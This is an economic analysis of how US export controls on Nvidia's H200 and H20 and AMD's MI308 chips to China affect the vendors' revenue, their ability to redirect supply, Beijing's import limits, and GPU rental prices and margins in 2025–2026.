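IFP calls the switch direct evidence that H200 capacity would otherwise serve American customers. That seems a little strong, because the report of the switch relies on two unnamed people and doesn't say how many wafers moved or when the extra Rubins would be ready. The H200 and Rubin use different generations of wafer production, memory and packaging, so this was the slow kind of substitution. The report is better evidence that Nvidia wanted to redirect capacity and expected to be able to than of how many chips it gained.

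Nvidia also reversed the decision quickly. On 17 March, Huang told reporters that Nvidia had received purchase orders from many Chinese customers and was restarting production (Axios, *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China*, 2026). He said the outlook was different from a couple of weeks earlier (Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China*, 2026).

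Nvidia went back to making H200s less than two weeks later, in the middle of a shortage, which is puzzling if Rubins are always the better use of capacity. The H200 may earn more per wafer than newer chips do, for the reason given above. Nvidia may have had HBM3e stacks and 4-nanometre wafers on order that it couldn't use for Rubins at short notice. IFP also cites industry sources who say that the American firm Amkor handles most of the packaging of H200s for China, which would ease the pressure on TSMC's packaging lines. Or Nvidia may have accepted lower profits for a while to keep its Chinese customers. If any of the first three explanations is right, blocking an H200 sale costs Nvidia money even when its newer chips are sold out.

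Nvidia's public statements support the same conclusion. When Chinese orders came in after Trump's announcement in December 2025, the company said that licensed H200 sales would have "no impact" on its ability to supply American customers, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA H200 AI GPUs Witness Massive Demand In China*. In September 2025, it had denied that H20 sales were reducing supply of its other products and said it had enough H100s and H200s to fill every order without delay, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Debunks Reports of H100/H200 AI GPUs Being Sold Out*.

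Nvidia's assurances that selling H200s to China takes nothing from American customers suit a company that wants export licences, but they are also awkward for supporters of the controls. If the assurances are right, refusing a sale gives American customers no extra chips, and Nvidia loses the whole sale. If they are wrong, Nvidia can replace at least part of the sale with sales to American customers. It is therefore hard to argue that exports are harmless to American buyers and also that controls cost Nvidia nothing, or that exports take chips from American buyers and also that controls cost Nvidia the full value of every refused order.

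Nvidia could still be right in a narrower sense. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the company was considering adding H200 capacity because Chinese orders exceeded its production. If TSMC had found that capacity, the sales to China might have left Nvidia's American customers unaffected but substantially reduced the supply to other chip designers' customers.

### Finished chips

Nobody can reuse the memory from a finished H200 in a B200, so unmet demand for newer chips doesn't help much with H200s already in stock.

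At its combined sales rate for H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia would have needed more than seven years to sell its reported stock of 700,000 H200s. IFP therefore finds only weak public evidence that exporting existing H200s at current prices would take chips from American customers.

The vendor could redirect the chips by cutting the price. IFP cites industry sources saying some customers can get H200s for $17,000–19,000. If Nvidia redirected all 700,000 but had to sell them at $18,000 rather than the reported Chinese price of $27,000, it would take in $6.3 billion less, a third of the revenue. For a chip that no open buyer wants, the loss can be close to the full value, as Nvidia found with the H20.

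Timing therefore matters as much as the rule itself. Nvidia made many of the H200s meant for China before it knew whether it could deliver them. The first shipments under the new licences made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). At $27,000 each, that is fewer than about 33,000 chips, compared with the 250,000 that Nvidia had reportedly made for Chinese customers by early March. On 17 November, interim chief executive Colette Kress, who had just replaced Huang, said that Nvidia would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia will need to find buyers elsewhere for any it still has.

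### Capacity booked in advance

Large customers start arranging advanced capacity with TSMC two to three years ahead of production, and some pay in advance. Memory makers negotiate volumes and prices 6–12 months ahead. Because these plans already exist when the government blocks a sale, redirecting supply in the short run might seem impossible.

TSMC's customers reserve capacity and decide later what to make with it. IFP notes that they don't order a particular product far in advance, because designs and production methods change too quickly. A firm that has booked a year of wafers can therefore still change which chips some of them become. If a buyer's order falls through, the vendor keeps the capacity it booked. Nvidia had booked enough CoWoS packaging for 2026 to move work between its own products without taking another company's place.

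Nvidia has since booked much more supply. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates (the boards that chips sit on), packaging, testing and optical parts, with the extra supply due in 2027 and 2028. Kress told investors in November that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). These agreements make redirection easier as long as open buyers want the chips. If demand fell, Nvidia would have to pay for capacity it couldn't fill.

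Nvidia can't quickly change the type of input it has agreed to buy. It can put HBM3e stacks in B200s, for example, but not in Rubins. Redirection gets harder as unrestricted buyers move on from Blackwell, because fewer current products then use the same memory as the H200.

### Other chip designers

IFP considers two ways Nvidia could make new H200s for China. It could use wafers, memory and packaging it already had, and make fewer Blackwells and Rubins. Or it could get extra capacity from its suppliers, and if they had none to spare, other chip designers' customers would lose out. Google, Amazon, AMD, Microsoft and Apple all use TSMC, so even people who buy iPhones could lose out.

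If a government refuses the order, Nvidia keeps the capacity in the first case and makes something else with it. In the second, it may have to hand the capacity back, and TSMC decides who gets it. TSMC reportedly could not give Google all the packaging it asked for in late 2025, so another buyer was available. The factories would then stay full and unrestricted buyers would get more chips, but Nvidia would lose the margin on the refused order to a competitor.

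For example, suppose Nvidia would have filled 80% of a $1 billion H200 order from capacity it had already booked and the rest from extra capacity it had to request. If it redirects the booked capacity at the same margin but loses the extra capacity to Google before production begins, it loses $200 million in revenue and roughly $150 million in gross margin. The real split is private, but most of the capacity probably comes from Nvidia's own allocation, since Nvidia holds more than half of the packaging output projected for 2026 and sells few H200s outside China. A smaller vendor with less booked capacity may find it harder to redirect capacity from a refused order.

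### Power and data centres

Open buyers also need somewhere to put the chips. A cloud company without enough land, cooling or electricity for its data centres won't pay for more accelerators until it can install them. If enough buyers were in that position, the vendor would have no one to redirect the chips to, even with a long order book.

On Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, a UBS analyst asked Huang whether power, financing, memory or chip production was most likely to limit growth. According to VectorShift's summary, Huang answered that all of them were constraints at that scale, but that the company could solve them through planning and partnerships. He was unlikely to tell investors otherwise, so his answer is weak evidence.

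Later evidence suggests that chips remained the tighter limit. In August 2026, Nvidia forecast 70% revenue growth for its next financial year and warned of memory component shortages, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026). Huang said at the time that "unconstrained growth would be a lot higher". Kerravala writes that the largest cloud companies then brought Vera Rubin systems into use in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell systems took. Buyers short of electricity or space would probably have been slower, although the cloud companies may have been filling sites they had prepared long before.

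Redirection would also mostly have given buyers chips they had already ordered, but earlier. IFP estimates that the January 2026 rule could have allowed exports of up to a million H200s. Even if Nvidia had used the memory for all of them to make B200s instead, it would have made 750,000, or about a fifth of the Blackwells already on order at the end of 2025. The buyers would have needed electricity sooner, which can be a problem for those with unfinished buildings, but they had presumably planned to find it.

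A power shortage would hurt resale of finished H200s more than sales of Rubins, because newer accelerators generally do more computing per watt. A cloud company short of electricity might turn down an H200 even at a steep discount but still want a Rubin. If one customer isn't ready for its Rubins, Nvidia can offer them to the next in the queue. It would lose sales only if most of its customers ran out of room at about the same time.

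## How much revenue have the controls cost Nvidia and AMD?

Nvidia and AMD have published several figures for what the controls cost them. These figures measure different things, though people often quote them as if they were equivalent. For a vendor with other customers waiting, the largest figure can be many times the smallest.

### Three measures of loss

A write-down is an accounting charge a company takes when its inventory is worth less than it cost. The charge can also cover components the company has promised to buy but no longer needs. Sales not made in China are the orders the vendor had to turn away, valued at the selling price. The net loss is the fall in the vendor's total revenue after it has sold what it can to other buyers.

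In the invented example, the vendor makes 100,000 chips a year, charges $25,000 for each and sells 20,000 of them to restricted buyers. Suppose a ban arrives after the vendor has made 5,000 of those 20,000 chips in a special export version, which cost $7,500 each to make and which no open buyer wants. The vendor uses the capacity meant for the other 15,000 to make ordinary chips for open buyers in the queue.

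| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting charge | 5,000 × $7,500 | $37.5m |
| Sales not made to restricted buyers | 20,000 × $25,000 | $500m |
| Net loss | $500m − (15,000 × $25,000) | $125m |

The vendor's profit also falls by $125 million, since it spends as much on production as it would have without the ban. The 5,000 export chips would have brought in $125 million, of which $37.5 million would have covered the cost of making them. The lost sales therefore already include the charge, and adding it to them would count that cost twice.

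Companies have to publish the charge, so it is the easiest of these figures to find. The net loss is what matters for working out who bears the cost, but it is the hardest to find because it depends on what the company would have sold under a different rule.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The first controls seem to have cost Nvidia little. In August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed licences to export the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia warned that this put about $400 million of sales that quarter at risk, roughly a tenth of its data-centre revenue, but later said that sales of alternative products in China had largely made up for it. Chinese customers were still buying from Nvidia, in the form of slightly weaker chips, so this was not redirection.

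The October 2023 rule stopped sales of those weaker versions too. Nvidia first played down the effect, but in November it told investors that it expected sales to fall sharply in China and the other affected countries, which had usually brought in 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. It expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for the fall. Colette Kress, then the finance chief, said Nvidia's forecast would have been higher without the rules.

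Nvidia expected its total revenue to grow despite the rules, but Kress thought it would have grown faster without them. Her remark implies that the rules reduced Nvidia's revenue on net, at least in that quarter.

In the quarter to January 2024, Nvidia's total revenue was $22.1 billion, 265% more than a year earlier, and China's share of data-centre revenue had dropped to a mid-single-digit percentage. In the previous quarter, 20–25% of data-centre revenue would have been about $2.9–3.6 billion. If China's share was now 5%, it was worth about $0.9 billion. So Nvidia's quarterly sales to the affected countries fell by something like $2–3 billion, while its data-centre sales to everyone else rose by about $6 billion. (The comparison is rough because the earlier share includes a few countries besides China.)

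Some of that $6 billion probably came from redirected supply. The A800 and H800 were nearly the same as the chips that buyers in unrestricted markets were waiting for, so Nvidia could use most of the same parts for either. But Nvidia was also getting more chips from its suppliers every quarter, and would have sold more to those buyers anyway. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the growth came from redirection.

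### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia built the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll*, the company sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter to April 2025, out of total revenue of $44.1 billion. After the government imposed a licence requirement in April, Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion worth planned for that quarter.

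In May, Nvidia booked a charge of $4.5 billion, less than the $5.5 billion it had warned of in April, which it said was because it had been able to reuse some materials. Without the charge, its adjusted gross margin would have been 71.3% instead of 61%. Nvidia found another use for about 18% of what it had expected to write off, a rare public measure of how much a company can redirect when a chip is built for one market.

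The next quarter was worse for the H20, as Nvidia shipped none to Chinese customers (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*). In May, Nvidia had forecast revenue of $45 billion for the quarter and said that the figure would have been about $8 billion higher without the new limits. Actual revenue was $46.7 billion (Gordon, 2025), including $41.1 billion from data centres, up 5% from the quarter before (Fortune, 2025).

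Growth of 5% was modest for Nvidia in this period because of lost H20 sales. Data-centre revenue excluding the H20 rose 17% in three months, from about $34.5 billion to $40.5 billion. That increase more than offset the loss of a product that had brought in more than a tenth of data-centre revenue.

In May, Huang told investors that Nvidia was writing off stock "that cannot be sold or repurposed", but Nvidia later sold a little of it. In August, it disclosed that it had sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China and had therefore reversed $180 million of the earlier charge, or only 4% of it. If the reversal covered the cost of all the chips in that sale, the customer paid about 3.6 times what they cost to make, which is well above a clearance price. The true ratio could be lower, because Nvidia may not have written down all of those chips.

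Nvidia probably lost close to $10 billion in revenue over these two quarters, after counting the $650 million it recovered by selling elsewhere. It missed $2.5 billion of H20 sales in the first quarter and about $8 billion in the second. It had probably already made most of these chips or ordered the parts for them, so it had little capacity to redirect to other chips. The $4.5 billion charge is consistent with this. If the goods cost that much and would have sold for $10.5 billion, their gross margin would have been 57%, which is plausible for a weaker chip from a company whose average margin was above 70%.

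Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the financial year to January 2026, 65% more than the year before. A loss of $10 billion is more than twice the widely reported charge, but it is between 4% and 5% of that revenue, and the year was still Nvidia's best up to then.

Huang gave a much larger figure in August 2025, when he said China could be a $50 billion opportunity that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products there. At best, this is an estimate of the sales Nvidia missed in China. Nvidia would have needed nearly a quarter more output to fill those orders on top of all its others. If it couldn't get that output, much of the $50 billion would have replaced sales to buyers the controls don't restrict. Huang was also campaigning for export licences at the time, which gave him a strong reason to choose a large figure.

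### Why a chip for one market costs the vendor money in a shortage

Buyers not subject to the controls were short of computing power in 2025, but they were still selective about chips. The H20 can do about 296 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, roughly 15% of what the H200 can do. A cloud company that filled a data centre with H20s would use up space, power and networking equipment for a fraction of the processing that H200s would provide. Nvidia kept the H20's memory fast, which helps with running trained AI models, and this may be why one customer outside China wanted some.

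As with finished H200s, buyers waiting for other chips couldn't reduce the loss on H20s that had already been made, and a vendor has to take that risk months ahead. Nvidia ordered parts for the H20 to suit a limit that the government could change at any time, and did change with little notice. Six months' warning would have made the charge far smaller, because Nvidia could have sold the stock and cancelled some of the parts. But Chinese firms would have used the same six months to stockpile H20s, which would have defeated much of the rule's purpose.

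A blocked chip should cost the vendor less if it is closer to what buyers in unrestricted markets want, as the H800 and H200 were. The H20 was the furthest from what those buyers wanted, and it led to by far the largest charge.

### AMD's MI308

AMD had designed the MI308 for China in the same way. In April 2025 it warned of charges of up to about $800 million, and booked roughly that amount in the quarter to June. It also estimated that the restrictions would reduce its 2025 revenue by about $1.5 billion. That was about 4% of its actual revenue that year, $34.6 billion, and nearly the same proportion as Nvidia's loss.

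AMD probably had less chance to redirect sales to other buyers. Its revenue from AI accelerators fell year over year in the June quarter, which AMD attributed to lost MI308 sales and the changeover to its next generation of chips. A vendor with a long queue could more easily have filled the gap with other products. Buyers not restricted by the controls were short of accelerators in general, but most were waiting for Nvidia's.

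A charge can also shrink later, as AMD's did for the MI308. In the last quarter of 2025, AMD sold about $390 million worth of MI308s to China under licence and reversed about $360 million of the charge. Its net charge for the year fell to about $440 million, and its missed sales in China fell from an expected $1.5 billion to perhaps $1.1 billion. It forecast about another $100 million of MI308 sales in China for the first quarter of 2026. The buyers AMD had made the chip for still wanted it, so part of AMD's loss was a delay in sales.

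Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, even though Kress had said in August that sales could reach $5 billion if geopolitical problems eased. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), she said that large orders had never materialised because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

### The H200 in 2026

The sums in 2026 have been smaller relative to Nvidia's size. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported a charge of $0.4 billion on H200 stock and purchase commitments in the first half of its financial year, as demand fell. That was about a fifth of the $2.1 billion of stock and commitments it wrote off over those six months, and the rest was routine.

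Nvidia's sales to China were under 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, then picked up briefly. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported. At the reported price of $27,000 each, those sales equal about 89,000 H200s.

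Kress gave no reason for ending these shipments in November. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* gives Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter as $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, assuming no such sales. That margin is $3.9 billion, so a repeat of the $2.4 billion would fall within it.

The forecast growth is smaller than it looks because the quarter has 14 weeks rather than 13. Revenue per week would rise by 4%, from about $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion, whereas total revenue grew by 20% in the previous quarter. Losing the Hopper sales explains about two percentage points of that slowdown. The rest may be caution, since Nvidia forecast revenue of $54 billion for the quarter to October 2025 and reported $57 billion, then forecast $65 billion for the next quarter and reported $68.1 billion.

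The net loss on the H200 should be well below $2.4 billion a quarter. If Nvidia found other buyers for 89,000 H200s at $18,000, the middle of the range IFP's sources gave, it would lose about $0.8 billion. That assumes unrestricted buyers still want that many chips from 2024, and the price would probably fall further if Nvidia tried to sell several quarters' worth at once.

Chinese firms may also spend some of the money on other Nvidia products. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the export rules allow. Their combined sticker price was over $35 billion, more than ten times what Nvidia appears to have earned from licensed H200s. These are orders rather than deliveries, and large customers rarely pay the sticker price.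 But if Nvidia fills even a third of them, its sales of permitted products in China will be much larger than the Hopper sales it has just given up. An estimate of the net loss has to subtract any such sales that the controls caused, as with the weaker chips of 2022.

### Washington's limits and Beijing's

American controls do not account for all of the missing Chinese sales, because since August 2025 the Chinese government has been turning away chips that the American government had agreed to let through. Nvidia says that it received licences for some H20 sales from that month, but that Beijing restricted the purchases and the company could not sell the stock. It gives a similar account of the H200 licences that began in February 2026.

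| Quarter ending | Nvidia's total revenue | Accelerators sold for the Chinese market | Main obstacle to selling more |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $22.1bn | Mid-single-digit share of data-centre revenue | Washington |
| April 2025 | $44.1bn | $4.6bn of H20s | Washington |
| July 2025 | $46.7bn | No H20s to China | Washington |
| October 2025 | $57.0bn | About $50m of H20s | Beijing for the H20, Washington for better chips |
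| July 2026 | $96.2bn | Under $0.9bn of H200s | Beijing for the H200, Washington for newer chips |
| October 2026 | $115.8bn | $2.4bn of Hopper chips | Beijing for the H200, Washington for newer chips |

If the losses are divided this way, the US government caused the roughly $10 billion loss between April and July 2025, and the Chinese government prevented most of the H20 sales that might have followed. The US licence terms still made H200 sales less attractive, because they require the chips to go through the United States for inspection, where Nvidia pays a 25% tariff that it says it cannot pass on to customers.

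Beijing's limit on the H200 also seems to have been much tighter than the American one. AsiaOne cites a report in the technology publication *The Information* that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips, while IFP estimates that the American rule could have allowed up to a million. At $27,000 each, possible sales would be less than $5.4 billion under Beijing's limit and up to $27 billion under the American rule.

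The clearest sign of China's limit on imports is a stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 of the chips were there in early November 2026, awaiting Beijing's approval for large-scale imports. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips that reached it lawfully had already cleared the American controls.

The stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia's reported licensed sales were at most about $3.3 billion for the two quarters to October. Nvidia or an intermediary may still have owned most of the chips, or the count may have been too high. If Nvidia owns them, it may face another charge, since its H200 charge up to July was only $0.4 billion.

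The two governments' effects are hard to separate completely. Nvidia writes that after American legislators proposed compulsory features in its chips, Chinese officials questioned the security of the H20, which discouraged customers. In September 2025, Chinese antitrust regulators also preliminarily found that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them the degraded chips that American rules required. Some of Beijing's refusals were therefore a response to American policy and might not have happened without it.

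China also wants its own chip industry, and might have limited Nvidia's sales even without US export controls. Before April 2025, Beijing let Chinese firms buy billions of dollars' worth of H20s every quarter, which suggests its resistance was weaker then. But the H20 was a weak product with good local alternatives on the way. Nobody knows whether Beijing would have blocked Blackwells, because Washington has never let Nvidia sell them there.

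### Why record revenue doesn't settle the question

Nvidia's loss from the controls is the difference between its revenue and what it would have earned under a different rule. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $81.6 billion, 85% more than in the quarter of the H20 charge. Supporters of the controls often cite Nvidia's growth as proof that it has lost nothing, but growth only compares revenue with the year before.

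Suppose that in the year after the ban, the vendor in the invented example can make 150,000 chips instead of 100,000, and demand hasn't changed. Without the ban, open and restricted buyers together would take all 150,000 at $25,000 each, for revenue of $3.75 billion. With the ban, open buyers want only 130,000 at that price, so the vendor cuts the price to $23,000 to sell all 150,000. Its revenue is $3.45 billion, a record and 38% more than the $2.5 billion it earned before the ban, but $300 million less than it would have been without the ban.

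Revenue could equally rise with no loss at all, if the queue of open buyers were long enough to absorb every chip. Total revenue looks much the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an outsider would need data that Nvidia doesn't publish:

- Shipments to open buyers before and after a refusal, set against the schedule Nvidia had already promised them. If redirection works, their chips should arrive early.
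- Orders for wafers, memory and packaging. If Nvidia cuts them after a refusal, it has lost sales rather than moved them.
- Stock by product. A pile of one chip that nobody is buying means a loss, whatever the queue for other chips.
- The prices that open buyers actually pay, since a vendor can keep its factories full by giving discounts.

For example, these figures would show whether Nvidia, some months after its March 2026 switch from H200s to Rubins, shipped more Rubins than it had planned in February. Its published revenue for the year can't show this, because Rubin sales were about to rise steeply with or without the extra wafers.

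Nvidia's public accounts show that its total inventory rose from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July, but its sales rose almost as fast. At both dates, inventory was about 1.3 times the cost of the products Nvidia sold that quarter. If export rules had left it with a huge pile of unsellable chips, that ratio would probably have jumped. Nvidia could still have a smaller pile. At its usual margin, 600,000 H200s would have cost around $4 billion to make, about an eighth of the July total, and a fall in inventory of other products could hide them.

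## Who gains from the redirected chips, and do prices fall?

In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, bought about $60 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products. The other buyers, who spent about $47 billion, included businesses, governments, AI laboratories that run their own data centres, and "neoclouds", younger companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialise in renting out AI chips. Some open buyers get extra chips and others only rent them, and a ban affects the two groups differently. The invented example left out this difference and treated open buyers as one group who all gained a little from a ban.

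### Which customers get the extra chips

Outsiders can't track individual redirected chips, but the way customers split growth in supply gives some idea of where those chips would go. S&P Global (2026) put sales in the July quarter at $48.7 billion to hyperscalers and $40.3 billion to other buyers. In the October quarter, hyperscalers bought $11.4 billion more and the others $7.2 billion more, so hyperscalers took about 61% of the increase. They had taken only about 41% of the increase in the July quarter, based on growth rates in FactSet's transcript of the August call, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Over both quarters, the split was close to even. Nvidia had expected the other buyers to lead growth in the October quarter, so the split seems hard to predict even for the company.

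The two groups also overlap. Hyperscalers rent capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own, so a chip sold to a neocloud may end up serving a hyperscaler's customers.

IFP estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power, so it would get about that share of redirected chips if they were distributed like existing ones. The US share of new chips may be lower, because Nvidia's sales to national AI projects, mostly through regional neoclouds, more than tripled in the year to July 2026.

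Chinese firms may still use some of the chips redirected to other countries. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a 51% non-Chinese quota. If the quota applies to capacity, Chinese firms could still rent up to 49% of it, subject to the US rule that took effect ten days later.

### Who is served first

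In April 2026, Huang described a first-in, first-out queue, but by November Nvidia was emphasizing customers' readiness. According to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and translation of Nvidia's latest investor call, the company charges all customers the same price and gives priority to those with sites ready and money in place.

That rule favours companies that planned early. Huang said in August that buyers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. Amazon's cloud business can do that, and has agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. A start-up with nowhere to put a chip has to wait, even if it would pay more for one.

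Nvidia also influences which customers are ready and funded. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories, and its guarantees for customers and their projects had reached $118 billion by November. In August, Kress expected laboratories that rely on Nvidia's financial support to account for about a quarter of its business in the next financial year. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support smaller buyers, because hyperscalers design their own accelerators and most other customers don't. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, lists CoreWeave and Nebius alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the first companies running Vera Rubin systems.

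The single price is a simplification, because large buyers often negotiate discounts. Nvidia also told investors in August that it had given some financially strong customers longer to pay for large orders, which amounts to a small discount.

### Rents have risen

The typical H200 rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025, and prices have kept rising in 2026. Nebius raised its list prices for on-demand chip rentals, effective 1 October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

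| Chip | Hourly price before | Hourly price from 1 October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 (a newer Blackwell) | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

Customers on long contracts are paying more as well. Kress said in November that some were renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch.

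The rise has not been steady. The B200's rental price reached $6.11 an hour on 30 May and then fell back, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that it would return to that level, according to TechNews 科技新報's *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price at $9.52 by late November, more than 50% above the May figure, though the two sources may measure prices differently.

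Chip prices are harder to track. Blackwood notes that Nvidia published neither the number of Vera Rubin systems it shipped nor their average price. Nvidia says its revenue from each gigawatt of data centre has risen from $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, but the newer systems contain more equipment and do far more work. The clearest sign of a price rise for comparable products is that Nvidia has agreed increases that take effect at the start of its next financial year, in early 2027.

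### Rising rents don't show that the controls have no effect

A control can lower prices compared with what they would have been, even while prices rise. Suppose that in the year of the ban, open buyers in the invented example want 55,000 more chips than before at every price, and the vendor can still make only 100,000. With the ban, the clearing price is $33,500. Without it, restricted buyers would take 15,000 of the chips and the price would be $35,000. The ban therefore makes chips $1,500 cheaper, but a comparison of prices before and after it would miss this because the price still rises from $30,000 to $33,500.

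This shows only that rents can rise even if a control makes them lower than they would otherwise be. Finding the effect in actual prices would require separating it from everything else that moves them, and a small effect would be easy to miss. For example, the B300's rental price fell 5.7% in one week in November, though the export rules did not change that week.

### How large the effect could be

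Licensed Hopper sales in China made up about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. If Nvidia redirected all of that supply, open buyers would get roughly 2% more. By the formula from the invented example, the clearing price would fall by about 2% at an elasticity of one and about 1% at an elasticity of two.

If open buyers' demand had an elasticity of one, they would take 2% more chips at a 2% lower price and spend the same total as before, so Nvidia would in effect earn nothing from the redirected chips. A vendor charging the clearing price would then make more profit by producing fewer chips and charging more for each. If production costs are a quarter of the price, as they are for Nvidia, using the last of the capacity is profitable only if the elasticity is at least 1.33. Nvidia sells all it can make, so either the elasticity is at least that high or Nvidia charges less than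 the clearing price.

The effect would be much larger if Chinese firms could buy freely. Two figures suggest how much they might want. IFP cites reports that they had ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026. At $27,000 each, those would cost $54 billion, or about 13% of the revenue Nvidia expects this financial year. Before the October 2023 rule, China and a few other affected countries accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

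| What restricted buyers would have bought | Share of the vendor's sales | Fall in clearing price, elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Hopper purchases in October 2026 quarter | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2 million H200s in a year | 13% | 13% | 7% | 3% |
| China's share before October 2023 | 20–25% | 20–25% | 11–13% | 5–7% |

The table assumes that total supply is fixed, that the vendor can redirect all of it at equal value, and that the elasticity stays constant as the price falls. The lower two rows also assume that Beijing would have let the chips in.

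These are falls in the clearing price, and Nvidia's own price need not fall while customers are queuing for chips. In August, Kress said that customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double in the next financial year, but that supply would allow growth of about 70%. That implies customers wanted about 18% more than Nvidia could deliver, presumably without counting China, which Nvidia leaves out of its outlook. The true gap is probably smaller, because customers may exaggerate their needs in a shortage and Nvidia has since raised its growth forecast to 75%. If some gap remains, the redirected chips, if they affect Nvidia's prices at all, are more likely to limit an increase in 2027 than to cause a cut.

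Rents are closer to a market-clearing price, so any effect should appear there first. It would start small because cloud customers can rent chips made in any year. China's purchases in the October quarter were equivalent to about 89,000 H200s, while Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited by IFP. The purchases equal about 2% of those chips and a smaller share of all accelerators in use.

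A fall in rents would also affect open buyers differently. AI laboratories and start-ups that rent computing power would pay less, while cloud companies would earn less on every chip they already own. A cloud company would gain overall only if the profit on its extra chips exceeded that loss.

### Who keeps the scarcity rent

Scarcity rent is the income a seller earns above its costs because supply can't expand. Each firm between the memory factory and the cloud customer could collect some of it, depending on how freely it can raise its price.

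Cloud companies seem to be gaining a good deal. They buy chips at Nvidia's posted price and rent them out at the market rate. An H200 rented 80% of the time at Nebius's new list price would bring in about $38,000 a year, more than the $30,000–34,000 that American online sellers were asking for the chip earlier in 2026. The cloud company has to pay for the building, networking, electricity and staff out of that revenue, and customers with long contracts usually pay less than the list price. Still, Kress said in August that hyperscalers' profit margins were growing, which fits the idea that they are keeping some of the benefit of the shortage.

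Nvidia also shares in rising rents without raising its chip prices. It guarantees some neoclouds a minimum income from part of a data centre, which helps them to borrow, and in return takes a share of their rental income above that minimum. Kress said that Nvidia "get[s] paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent. Falling rents could cost Nvidia money, since it would have to make up the difference if income dropped below the minimum.

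Memory makers are taking a growing share of the gains. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the July quarter and 74.8% for October, and expects 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027. In November 2025, Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, was still trying to hold the margin in the mid-seventies despite rising costs, according to Climateer Invest (2025). In August 2026, she blamed the expected fall on "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go higher.

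Her explanation is plausible, and the controls can't account for much of the fall in gross margin. Kress said that Nvidia's H200 sales to China had below-average margins, so ending them should raise the average slightly. Even if redirection had lowered all of Nvidia's prices by 2%, its gross margin would have dropped by only about half a percentage point.

Nvidia forecasts a gross margin of 71.5% on revenue of $130 billion, which would give it about $4.3 billion less gross profit than its October margin would have. Weekly gross profit would stay at about $6.6 billion while weekly revenue rose by 4%, so Nvidia's suppliers would collect all of the extra revenue. Most of that would presumably go to memory makers, although the new systems may also cost more to build for other reasons. Nvidia's forecasts also tend to be cautious.

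Nvidia expects to recover some of this as its price increases take effect, and forecasts a margin of 72–73% for its next financial year. Shilov also links its new pricing to rising costs. A lower margin can still mean a higher profit on each product. Suppose Nvidia earns a margin of 72.5% after raising its prices by 15%, about the increase that server makers had told customers to expect, according to Fortune. A product that sold for $100 in October and cost $25.20 to make would now sell for $115 and cost about $31.60. Nvidia's profit on it would rise from $74.80 to $83.40, and its customers would pay more than the full increase in costs. At that margin, any price increase above about 3% would leave Nvidia with a higher profit per product than in October. Fortune's figure is for whole servers, so Nvidia's own increase may be different.

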